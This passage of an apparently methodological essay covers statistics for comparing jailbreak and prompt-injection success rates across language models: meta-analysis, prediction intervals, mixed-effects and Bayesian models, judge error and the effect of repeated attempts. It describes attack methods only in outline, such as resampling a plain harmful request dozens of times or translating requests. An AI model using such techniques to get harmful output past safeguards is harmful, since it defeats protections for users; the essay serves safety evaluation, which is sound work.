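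Studies of attack success are more like studies of disease prevalence than clinical trials, because they measure a proportion in a single group, often with large samples. Higgins and López-López cite a survey of 134 meta-analyses of disease prevalence, in which the median I-squared was 96.9%. Among Cochrane reviews of trials with yes-or-no outcomes, the median was 22%. An I-squared above 90% is therefore to be expected in a large attack study.

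I-squared is useful for planning a test. A value of 81% means about a fifth of the observed variance is noise, so using more prompts per model would noticeably improve a ranking. At 99%, more prompts would hardly change the ranking, and the money would be better spent on testing more models.

Higgins and López-López recommend reporting tau, ideally with a prediction interval, to show how much the effects vary. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* found that only 26% of the meta-analyses in its sample reported tau or its square.

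### The average model and the next model

The confidence interval for the mean shows how precisely the study estimates μ. The standard deviation of the twelve log-odds is 1.18, so the standard error of their mean is 1.18/√12, or 0.34. Because the standard deviation is estimated from twelve values, the interval uses a multiplier of 2.20, from the *t* distribution with 11 degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96. Converted back to percentages, the interval runs from 19% to 51%.

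This interval is 32 points wide, while the common-effect interval was about three. The wider interval allows for the possibility that a different dozen models would have had a different average. With nearly equal weights, this calculation is almost the same as the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014) found in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward* that this method considerably outperforms DerSimonian and Laird's approach, which often produces the wrong rate of false positives. DerSimonian and Laird's interval for the twelve models would be narrower, from 21% to 47%.

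Neither interval shows where an individual model is likely to fall. A prediction interval does, by combining the uncertainty about the mean with the spread of the true rates:

μ ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²).

For the twelve models, the prediction interval is -0.72 ± 2.20 × √(1.381 + 0.116). In percentages, the true ASR of another comparable model should fall between 3% and 88%. Testing more models would shrink the confidence interval towards a single point but would narrow the prediction interval only a little. Even if the mean and tau were known exactly, the prediction interval would still run from about 5% to 83%.

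IntHout and colleagues argued for prediction intervals in a 2016 paper. In one of their examples, a review of seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps, the steroids reduced symptoms by an average of 0.51 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.96, so they seemed to work. But the prediction interval for the true effect in a new setting ran from a reduction of 1.60 to an increase of 0.58, and IntHout's team calculated a 15% chance that this effect would be zero or harmful. They then checked 479 Cochrane meta-analyses that had found both a statistically significant effect and some heterogeneity. In 72% of them, the prediction interval included the possibility of no effect.

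Reviews of language models often leave out the prediction interval. In *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions*, Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues (2026) combined 39 studies, mostly of old versions of ChatGPT and its rivals. They report an average accuracy of 63.7%, with a confidence interval from 60.3% to 67.1% and an I-squared of 91.5%. The individual results range from 25% to 100%, partly because of sampling error and differences in the questions. Neither the confidence interval nor I-squared shows how wide that range is, so a reader might expect most models to score in the sixties.

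Evaluators can also use a prediction interval to estimate what proportion of models will cross a given threshold. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, recommend reporting this proportion beside the interval. For the twelve models, the calculation gives a 28% chance that another model has a true ASR above 50%.

In fact, five of the twelve models (42%) have an observed rate above 50%. Twelve models are too few for that gap to prove anything, but it suggests a problem with assuming a normal distribution. Five of the rates lie between 51% and 71%, five between 9% and 17%, and only two in between, whereas a normal distribution would put most models near the middle. When the rates form two clusters, a plot of the individual models is more informative than any single interval.

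Prediction intervals are also unreliable when there are few models. *Response to commentary on “pembrolizumab in gestational trophoblastic neoplasia”* defends a cancer review that left them out, arguing that they are often poorly estimated with fewer than ten studies and could stretch from almost 0% to 100%. With three target models and the same mean and tau, the interval would indeed be that wide, running from 0.1% to 99%. It would be useless for choosing a model, but it would correctly show how little can be learned about a fourth model from three. The confidence interval for the mean is not a substitute, because it measures uncertainty about the average across models, not the range of results to expect from a new one.

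Even with more data, a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of the true distribution only on average. The interval from a particular set of models may cover much more or much less. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* urges caution even with methods whose average coverage is roughly right. The interval also applies only to models comparable to those tested. All twelve models here date from 2025 or earlier, so it is not a forecast for the leading models of late 2026.

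### How much a moderator explains

Once tau has shown that there is a difference to explain, meta-regression looks for the explanation. It adds a property of the models, *x*, to the equation:

*y*ᵢ = β₀ + β₁*x*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ.

The coefficient β₁ is the change in log-odds that goes with a one-unit change in the property. The *u*ᵢ now represent only the differences that remain between models with the same value of *x*. If the property predicts vulnerability well, their variance will be much smaller than before. The share of heterogeneity explained is

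R² = 1 - τ²(with the property)/τ²(without it).

This share excludes sampling error, so a property that predicted every model's true rate would have an R² of 100%. In an ordinary regression, the same property would have a lower R², because some of the observed variance is noise.

For example, the study ran six models locally in compressed form and the other six through hosted services. The typical ASR was 55% for the local models and 16% for the hosted ones. Accounting for how each model was run reduces τ² from 1.381 to 0.463, an R² of 66%. It also narrows the prediction intervals, which would run from 19% to 86% for another local model and from 4% to 49% for another hosted one.

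These predictions are more useful than a range from 3% to 88%, but they don't show that hosting makes a model safer. The six local models are also the only ones known to have fewer than 8 billion parameters, so size would "explain" the same 66%.

With so few models, a high R² can also arise by chance. If a meaningless yes-or-no property divided twelve models into two equal groups, it would appear to explain more than a quarter of τ² about one time in twenty. Researchers who tried ten such properties would have a 40% chance of finding at least one that appeared to explain that much.

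Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025) show in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* that a long list of properties can explain little more than a short one. They collected 195 results from 20 studies of programs that judge whether tweets are positive or negative. The average accuracy was 80%. A regression with 29 coefficients explained 33% of the variance between studies, and one with six explained 34%. A third, chosen using a stricter penalty for complexity, had an R² of -1%. R² can be negative here because each regression re-estimates the remaining variance, and including a useless property can raise that estimate.

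Rohde and colleagues also had several results from each study, so they split the heterogeneity into two levels and found that 71% of it lay between studies and 29% within them. A meta-analysis of attacks from different papers would need the same two levels, since the results in one paper share their prompts and judge.

### Shared prompts and zero successes

In the method so far, researchers first reduce each model's responses to a rate and a sampling variance, then analyse those summaries. *A re-evaluation of the ‘quantile approximation method’ for random effects meta-analysis* explains that the standard calculation assumes the trials are independent and treats their sampling variances as known. Independence is a reasonable assumption for clinical trials, which recruit different patients, but less so for attack studies, where every model usually receives the same prompts.

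If those prompts happen to be unusually effective, all the models will do worse together. Their errors are therefore correlated, which makes comparisons between them more precise. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the formula for two models A and B whose scores have a correlation of ρ:

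Var(A - B) = Var(A) + Var(B) - 2ρ√(Var(A) × Var(B)).

If the variances are equal and ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is about 70% of what it would be for independent scores. A two-stage analysis that ignores the correlation subtracts too much sampling variance and so slightly underestimates tau.

The average has the opposite problem, because an unlucky choice of prompts shifts every model in the same direction and adding more models does not cancel the error. This hardly matters with 400 prompts and a tau of 1.2, but with 20 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of the mean would be about twice the calculated one. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* treats its samples as independent and acknowledges that correcting for dependence between them would require the result for each prompt.

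The choice of prompts is a source of error only if the results are meant to apply beyond those prompts. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For a fixed set, the only randomness is in the model's replies. Estimates for the population need wider intervals, because a different set of questions would have given a different result. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark's questions but not on the population of similar questions.

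Zero successes cause a different problem. The log-odds of a 0% rate are minus infinity, and the formula for the sampling variance divides by zero. Six of the ten models tested by Jaiswal and colleagues had no successes in 94 attempts, so a two-stage analysis of the log-odds could not include them as they stand. The traditional fix is to add half a success and half a failure. This turns 0 out of 94 into log-odds of -5.2, but 0 out of 20 into -3.7. The gap of 1.5 is larger than tau for the twelve models, yet it reflects only the number of prompts. Rohde and colleagues, who had accuracies close to 100%, replaced log-odds with a transformation based on the arcsine function, which is finite at both 0% and 100%.

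A one-stage analysis handles both problems by working with the individual responses. It fits a logistic mixed-effects model, in which the log-odds that prompt *j* succeeds on target model *i* are

μ + *u*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ.

As before, *u*ᵢ is the model's vulnerability. The new term *w*ⱼ is the prompt's effectiveness. Every model that receives the prompt shares this term, so the calculation accounts for the correlation between their results. Moderators enter as extra terms, as in meta-regression.

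An observed success rate of zero causes no problem because the calculation uses the probability of the data under each possible true rate, not the logarithm of the observed rate. A model with a true rate of 1% has a 39% chance of resisting all 94 attacks, while one with a true rate of 5% has only a 0.8% chance. The fitted rate for a model that resists all 94 will be low but above zero.

NIST's *New Report*, which summarises work by Keller and colleagues, describes fitting mixed-effects models to the answers of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The resulting estimates for the wider population of questions were similar to simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. The method required additional assumptions, some of which the evaluators could check against the data.

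The one-stage method requires the outcome of every prompt on every model, which few papers publish. With only a table of counts, researchers can still fit a binomial version that handles zeros, but they can't separate out the effect of shared prompts. If most models have no successes and a few have many, as in the study by Jaiswal and colleagues, a normal distribution of vulnerabilities may fit badly whichever method they use. Tau from a model that includes prompt effects also isn't directly comparable with tau from a two-stage analysis of the same data. It is usually larger, because the two-stage analysis averages over easy and hard prompts, which pulls the models' log-odds together.

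### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A Bayesian analysis adds a prior distribution for each unknown quantity, including μ and tau, that describes which values seem plausible before the test. Combining the priors with the data produces a posterior distribution, and a 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. Because tau has a distribution instead of a single estimate, predictions for new models include the uncertainty about tau, which is especially helpful when there are few models.

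*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute. It is designed for tests of what AI systems can do, where a single task may cost hundreds of dollars and researchers may have fewer than 20 results per test. The same equations apply to attacks, with successful attacks counted instead of correct answers. The accompanying software reads logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation program.

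The framework uses partial pooling, in which each model's estimate also draws on data from the other models. In a simple version, the estimate is a weighted average of the model's own log-odds and the overall mean, with a weight of τ²/(τ² + *v*ᵢ) on the model's own result. Suppose a new model joined the twelve and failed 2 of 20 attacks. Its estimated ASR would move from 10% to about 14%, because a result from so few attacks could easily be luck. If it failed 40 of 400, the estimate would move only to 10.3%.

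In one example, Luettgau and colleagues estimate the overall performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model answered about 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the questions would be close to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate is midway between the two scores, and its uncertainty interval includes both.

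*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 follow-up, compared hierarchical Bayesian models with three simpler ways to calculate uncertainty. Methods that ignored how the data were grouped gave biased estimates and could make differences between models look significant when they were not. A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results, accounted for the grouping, but its estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times as sensitive to the amount of data as those of the Bayesian models.

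The choice of prior matters more when there are few results. In the Claude example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains makes any value above 0.2 on the log-odds scale unlikely. Data from thousands of questions can largely outweigh such a prior. But tau was about 1.2 for the twelve target models, and with only 20 prompts each, the same prior would pull their estimates much too close together. Researchers who use this method on attacks should choose a prior that allows for large differences and check whether a different prior changes the result.

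It is also risky to declare two models equivalent whenever the narrower credible interval lies entirely within the wider one, as Luettgau and colleagues do. An interval may be wide only because the model has had little testing. If an attack succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts on a new model, the 95% interval would run from roughly 17% to 69%. That contains the whole interval for Phi-3.5-mini, about 21% to 30%, so under this rule the two models would count as equally vulnerable after only ten attempts on the new one. A safer approach is to calculate an interval for the difference between the models and check whether it excludes every difference large enough to matter.

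## How much of the difference comes from the way success is measured?

The methods in the last section separate real differences from chance, but they take the recorded successes as given. If a judge misreads one model's answers more often than another's, or if testers make fifty attempts at each request on one model and only one on another, the measured attack success rates will differ even when the models are equally safe. Testing more prompts reduces sampling error but does not correct this kind of error.

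### What a rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability of success. That probability depends on how researchers combine several attempts at the same request into one result, and on their threat model. The threat model specifies which responses truly count as harmful, what range of requests an attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, such as how much the attacker knows about the target.

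Comparing two ASRs makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable, a condition that Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The comparison also needs measurement validity, meaning that each ASR accurately estimates its underlying probability. For this, the test requests must represent those in the threat model, and the judge's labels must match the threat model's definition of harm.

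Some test requests are hardly harmful. A 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreak methods used 160 requests chosen to break AI companies' rules, and the models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found several innocent ones, such as a question about using adult dating apps. They judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were allowed. On a set like this, a model can get a low attack success rate by refusing questions it should answer.

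Test conditions can also differ between models within a single test. The security company Gray Swan tests how well AI agents resist indirect prompt injection, and Anthropic publishes the results in its system cards, which describe its tests of each new model. For the Claude Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic left its screening software on, and the software could pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in 23% of the runs with Fable 5.1 and 60% of those with Fable 5, so most of Fable 5's runs partly tested a different model. The switch made little difference in this case, with attacks on Fable 5 succeeding in 1.13% of the runs that switched models and 1.43% of the others. But a meta-regression would still link Fable 5's size and training to answers that Opus 4.8 wrote.

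The same card corrects a labelling error in tests for earlier cards, where some runs marked "without thinking" had let the model reason before answering. Anyone who used those runs to study reasoning as a moderator would have compared two settings that both allowed reasoning.

### One attempt or many

If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

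1 - (1 - *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 1%, that is 10% for ten attempts, 63% for a hundred and 98% for 392.

The number 392 comes from a 2023 paper that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. Its method generated 392 responses to each request by varying the settings that control how a model chooses its words. A separate program picked the most promising response, and the attack succeeded if the judge counted that response as a success. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, the attack success rate was 89%. A rival method, which searches for text to add to the request, reached 31% with one response per request. The 89% is roughly the probability that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% is the probability that a single response does, so the difference between them does not show which attack is more effective.

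Chouldechova's team then tested whether the settings themselves mattered. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at each of 49 settings, using two sizes of Llama 2. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose as randomness increased.

This is possible because requests with very different probabilities of success can produce the same average. Suppose that 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. The ASR is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 49. If every request instead has a 20% chance on each attempt, the ASR is 20% after one attempt but practically 100% after 49. More randomness moved many requests from almost no chance of success to a small one, and a small chance adds up over many attempts. Two models with the same single-attempt ASR can therefore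 have very different ASRs after many attempts.

Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Using the 160 requests from the comparison of 17 jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat each plain question 50 times at a highly random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had a published success rate of 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were not identical, and some of the 160 requests were harmless, so 83% overstates the danger. Even so, a jailbreak given 50 attempts should have to beat that 83%, rather than the 31% for a single plain request.

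The number of attempts also affects the attack success rate for recent models. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 4.7% for one attempt in a Gray Swan prompt injection test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The table shows how its rate grew with more attempts and includes newer results from the Fable 5.1 system card. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate, using the largest number of attempts in each row.

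| Target model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | – | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – | 1.5% |

The first row comes from an earlier test than the others, so its rates are not comparable with theirs. In every row, the observed rate is lower than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that every scenario is equally vulnerable, but in practice some are compromised early and others resist almost every attack. For Opus 4.5, the observed rate is 36 points below the prediction, so its single-attempt rate would have been a poor predictor of its rate after 100 attempts.

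Single-attempt success rates can also be too coarse to distinguish between models that resist most attacks. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports a single-attempt rate of 0.1% for Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. After 100 attempts, the rates were 4.8%, 6.1% and 9.6%, respectively. Any rate from 0.05% to 0.15% rounds to 0.1%, so models with the same reported rate can differ by up to a factor of three.

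The same attempts can give a different picture depending on whether successes are counted by attempt or by scenario. In a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts but in 8 scenarios, or 20%. With added safeguards, attacks succeeded in fewer attempts (0.41%) but more scenarios (11), although Anthropic found that the change was within the range of chance. In a test where the models operated a computer's screen, Sonnet 4.6 looked worse than Opus 4.8 by attempts (12.0% against 7.1%) but slightly better by scenarios (6 of 14 against 7 of 14).

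### What the judge counts

Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share *a* of the requests. The judge recognises some of these successes, and the share it recognises is its true positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly counts some of the failures as successes, and that share is its false positive rate (FPR). The expected ASR is the sum of the two groups:

TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 - *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that each have a true success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, yet the measured success rate is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. The error rates in the table follow from those figures.

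| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy of the judge | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge labels more of model A's harmful answers as harmless and more of model B's harmless answers as harmful. With 400 prompts per model, the 14-point gap would be about four times its standard error, so it would show up as heterogeneity in Cochran's Q test. The gap is 0.57 on the log-odds scale, almost half the tau for the twelve models in the last section.

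Changing the judge has reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. In one attack study cited by Chouldechova's team, the attack success rate with a rule-based judge was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT-based judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much judges disagree by running eight attacks on three open models, with 50 requests each. Their keyword judge counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each response a risk score, and a language model scored how specific and convincing the answer was. For the attack that translates requests into less common languages, the success rate was 96.0% with the keyword judge, 62.7% with the classifier, and 2.7% with the language model.

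The researchers found one reason for the gap when they read 50 of Vicuna's final responses to this attack. In 31 of them, the model had translated the request back into English instead of answering it. A keyword judge wrongly counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal. But which judge was more lenient also depended on the attack. For an attack that wraps the request in a story, the classifier found no successes, while the model judge found a success rate of 37.3%.

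Averaging their published rates over the eight attacks shows how the choice of judge affects the comparison between models:

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Standard deviation of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 45% | 74% | 87% | 1.05 |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% | 0.40 |
| Model judge | 10% | 23% | 47% | 1.04 |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, but the size of the gaps between models depends on the judge. Qwen3 is 29 points more vulnerable than Llama 2 by keywords, 13 by the model judge and 3 by the classifier. A researcher who used only the classifier would find less than half the spread. When an attack produced several responses, the procedures also used different rules to choose which one to score, so some of the disagreement is between scores of different responses.

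For the attack that rewrote the request, the keyword judge put the success rate at 98% on Vicuna and 100% on Qwen3, while the model judge put it at 64% and 4%. The two judges therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the models differ. Nobody labelled these responses by hand, so the true rates are unknown.

Judge errors affect the measured success rate more when each request is tried many times. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, then 100 harmless replies to the same request have a 63% chance of including at least one false success. Nguyen's team sent Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests 100 times. With one response per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With 100, it was 100% under the keyword judge and 50% under the model judge, and some of the responses were incoherent or off topic.

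### The wording and randomness of a judge

Even when the same language model judges the responses, the result depends on the judge's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) compares twelve versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Some required a verdict on each claim in a response, others required one overall verdict, and some described the judge as an expert. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge the same responses from six models to 400 harmful requests, sent without any jailbreak. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

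Most of the variation came from incidental wording. Results for DeepSeek V3 differed by up to 20.1 points even between versions with the same structure and the same kind of introduction. Results varied most for requests about copyright, with a range of 39.6 points, perhaps because people disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. Results for requests about harassment did not vary, because no version labeled any response to them as harmful.

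The safest and least safe models kept their places under nearly every version, but the middle of the ranking was unstable. Under one version, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 both had a rate of 3.9%, while under another their rates were 5.2% and 17.7%. Zhang had no human labels to show which version was most accurate, so these results show only how much the versions disagree.

Judges based on language models can also give different verdicts on the same attack, because their replies may include randomness. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) collected up to ten verdicts on each attack from a judge. When they required all ten to be "harmful" instead of accepting the first, the ASR fell by 12 to 24 points in each of the 11 combinations of model, attack and judge. With the judge's randomness set to zero, the two rules gave identical results, so the drop came entirely from that randomness.

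The paper presents the single-verdict rates as inflated, which is a stronger claim than its data support. Requiring ten unanimous verdicts is a strict rule that can exclude responses that are very probably harmful. A response that the judge calls harmful 95% of the time would pass only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The experiment also evaluated only ten prompts, so one changed result moved the success rate by ten percentage points. The safe inference is that two studies with the same judge may still measure success differently.

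### Two decompositions that seem to disagree

Several researchers have tried to work out how much of the variation comes from each part of a test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) suggests that the choice of judges matters most, while *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the target model does.

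Messing used 36 prompts from a safety benchmark and, after exclusions, 141 responses from four mainstream models. Three language models judged every response under several wordings of the instructions. Differences between the judges' average verdicts accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how the judges reacted to the wording added 12.4%. Differences between the responses themselves contributed 20.8%. The judges' share stayed large when Messing left out any one judge.

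Gautam and colleagues tested a tool for comparing models where no benchmark exists, using eight Norwegian safety scenarios. One language model, the auditor, questioned the model being tested, the target. Another, the judge, rated each conversation on a five-level severity scale. The tool converted these ratings to a 0–100 scale and averaged them over the eight scenarios. The targets were three sizes of Qwen3.5, each in its normal form and in a version with its ability to refuse removed. Partial eta-squared, which is the variance due to a factor divided by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance, was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge.

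These three figures add up to more than 1 because each has a different denominator. Converted to shares of the total, they are roughly 39% for the target, 14% for the auditor and 12% for the judge, with 36% unexplained.

The two studies disagree mainly because they divided up different kinds of variance. Gautam and colleagues analysed the variance of the scores, while Messing analysed the variance of the estimated average, which is the uncertainty about a single number for all four models together. Averaging over 141 responses smooths out most of the variation between responses, but averaging over three judges smooths out much less of the variation between judges. If Messing had used four times as many responses, the judges' share would have risen from 43.8% to more than 60%, even with no more disagreement between the judges. Gautam's team also included models with no ability to refuse, which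 should make the targets differ more, but they report similar results when they analyse the normal and altered versions separately.

Messing also did not treat the target model as a separate factor. It counted each response as an item, so the 20.8% includes differences between the four models. Since 94% of the responses were safe, there was little room for the models to differ.

Both results could come from the same data. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for the true success rates of four models, 5 points for the judges' averages, and 40 points for individual yes-or-no verdicts. The variance between models (100) is then four times the variance between judges (25). But in an average over 141 responses and three judges, the judges contribute 25/3, or 8.3, to the variance, while the models and responses together contribute (100 + 1,600)/141, or 12.1. The judges therefore account for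 41% of the variance in the average.

The approach of Gautam and colleagues is better suited to explaining why models differ, because it separates the target's influence from the judge's. They argue that judges disagree mostly about the general level of the scores, and that this disagreement cancels out when two models are compared. They found this reassuring only for capable judges. The smallest judge dismissed 44% of the failures that the strongest rated as serious. The auditor's influence did not cancel out, since using a different auditor changed the differences between models.

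Their analysis has no term for a judge that treats some models differently from others, so it cannot estimate the size of that problem. Messing's figure for disagreements about particular responses may include some of this effect, but does not separate it from everything else about the response.

Zhang's table of 72 rates, for six models under twelve versions of the instructions, does let us estimate this. Consistent differences between models account for 71% of the variance in the rates, measured in percentage points. Shifts that the instructions caused in all models alike account for 18%, and shifts that varied from model to model account for the other 11%. Comparing models under the same version removes only the 18%. Models with rates near zero have little room to move, but that explains only part of the 11%, because the shifts were also uneven on the log-odds scale. Between one of the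 strictest and one of the most lenient versions, the log-odds changed by 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 0.5 for GPT-4.1.

These percentages apply to one judge and six models with a wide range of safety levels. If the models had been more alike, real differences between them would have explained a smaller share of the variance. Measurement would also produce much more variance in studies that mix different judges, attempts and requests than in a study that changes only the wording.

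### How measurement creates or hides a moderator

A judge with the same error rates for every model preserves their order but shrinks the differences between them, so a meta-regression would underestimate the effects of moderators. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, for example, two models with true attack success rates of 10% and 50% would score 36% and 60%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 24 because the safer model has more failed attacks that the judge can miscount as successes.

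A judge's errors are a bigger problem when their rate varies with a property of the models. The table gives two hypothetical cases in which the error rate differs between small and large models.

| Case | Models | True rate | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False pattern | Small | 20% | 90% | 25% | 38% |
| False pattern | Large | 20% | 90% | 5% | 22% |
| Hidden pattern | Small | 40% | 60% | 5% | 27% |
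| Hidden pattern | Large | 25% | 90% | 6% | 27% |

In the first case, size does not matter, but the judge mistakes many of the small models' rambling answers for harmful ones, so the regression would find an effect of size. In the second, the small models are more vulnerable, but the judge overlooks many of their harmful answers because they are badly written, so the regression would find no effect.

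There is some evidence of such errors in practice. In the experiment by Monteuuis and colleagues, switching from a small judge to a larger one lowered the ASR more for larger target models, by up to 20 percentage points for one with 70 billion parameters. The choice of judge would therefore have changed the apparent effect of model size, although with ten prompts a 20-point change could be only two results. Response length may also affect the judge's errors. HarmBench, which introduced a widely used set of attack tests, found that ASR falls when target models write longer responses. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, adding text to the end of a harmful answer should not normally make it harmless, so the judge's accuracy probably changes with length. If so, training a model to be brief could make it appear less safe.

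A model's style can have the same effect. Two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's safe answers as compliance because of their unusual style, but rarely made this error with other models. Judges based on language models also tend to favour text from models similar to their own. If the judge belongs to the same model family as some of the targets, family becomes a moderator of measured attack success for reasons unrelated to safety.

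False positives distort measured success rates most for the safest models, because almost all the attacks being judged have failed. Suppose two models each have a true attack success rate of 1%, and the judge correctly flags 90% of successful attacks. If it also wrongly flags 2% of failed attacks on one model and 5% on the other, their measured rates would be 2.9% and 5.9%. One model would look twice as vulnerable as the other, and most of the recorded "successes" on both would be false positives. Programs that check whether an agent carried out a specific action avoid many of these errors, which makes very low rates for prompt injection easier to trust than equally low rates for jailbreaks.

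If researchers know the judge's error rates for a model, they can reverse the formula:

*a* = (ASR - FPR)/(TPR - FPR).

This correction gives 50% for both the model that scored 46% and the one that scored 60%. To find the judge's error rates, someone must label a large sample of each model's responses by hand. With 50 truly successful attacks and 50 failures from model B, uncertainty about the error rates alone would leave a margin of about 13 percentage points either side of the corrected rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's accuracy for each target model, so nobody can yet correct most published comparisons.

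## Is a vulnerable model vulnerable to every attack?

The analyses so far give each model a single level of vulnerability. If one kind of attack usually succeeds against a model and another usually fails, the average success rate doesn't accurately describe its vulnerability to either. To find out how much this happens, researchers have to test the same models against the same set of attacks and check whether the models rank in the same order for each attack.

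### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, researchers try every attack on every model with every request. If each team tests its own models with its own attacks, nobody can tell whether a high success rate comes from a weak model or a strong attack. The same problem can arise within a single study when researchers tune an attack separately for each model, because the models then face different attacks under the same name.

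With crossed data, the mixed-effects model from the section on chance gains two terms. The log-odds that attack *k* succeeds on model *i* with request *j* are

μ + *u*ᵢ + *s*ₖ + *w*ⱼ + *m*ᵢₖ.

Each term after μ has its own variance, called a variance component.

| Term | What it describes | What a large variance means |
|---|---|---|
| *u*ᵢ | The model's general vulnerability | Some models are weaker against everything |
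| *s*ₖ | The attack's general strength | Some attacks work better on every model |
| *w*ⱼ | How easily the request gets through | Some requests succeed on most models |
| *m*ᵢₖ | The model's particular weakness to that attack | The gaps between models depend on the attack |

The last term is the model-by-attack interaction. A fuller analysis would add a model-by-request term, since even identically trained models can fail on different requests.

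Two of the components answer the question in this section's title. Against attack *k*, model *i* differs from the average model by *u*ᵢ + *m*ᵢₖ. Against another attack it has the same *u*ᵢ but a different *m*. The correlation between models' vulnerability to one attack and their vulnerability to another is therefore

*r* = τ²/(τ² + σ²ₘ),

where τ² is the variance of *u* and σ²ₘ is the variance of *m*. If there is no interaction, *r* is 1 and a model that is weak against one attack is equally weak, relative to other models, against the rest. If *r* is 0, a model's result on one attack is no guide to its result on the next.

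The smallest possible example has two models and two attacks:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Model B | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The two models have equal averages, and so do the two attacks, but every cell is 20 points away from 40%, so all the variance comes from the interaction between model and attack. Model B would look safer in a study that used only attack 1, and model A would look safer in one that used only attack 2. An attacker who knows the target model can pick the better attack and succeed 60% of the time against either model.

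Interactions that only widen or narrow the gap between models are harder to interpret, because they can depend on the scale. Suppose an attack multiplies the odds of success by six on every model. It raises the success rate from 2% to 11% on one model and from 20% to 60% on another. The gap between the two models grows from 18 to 49 percentage points but stays the same in log-odds, so there is no interaction on that scale. A reversal of the models' ranking appears on both scales, because converting percentages to log-odds keeps them in order.

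### The same attacks with and without pictures

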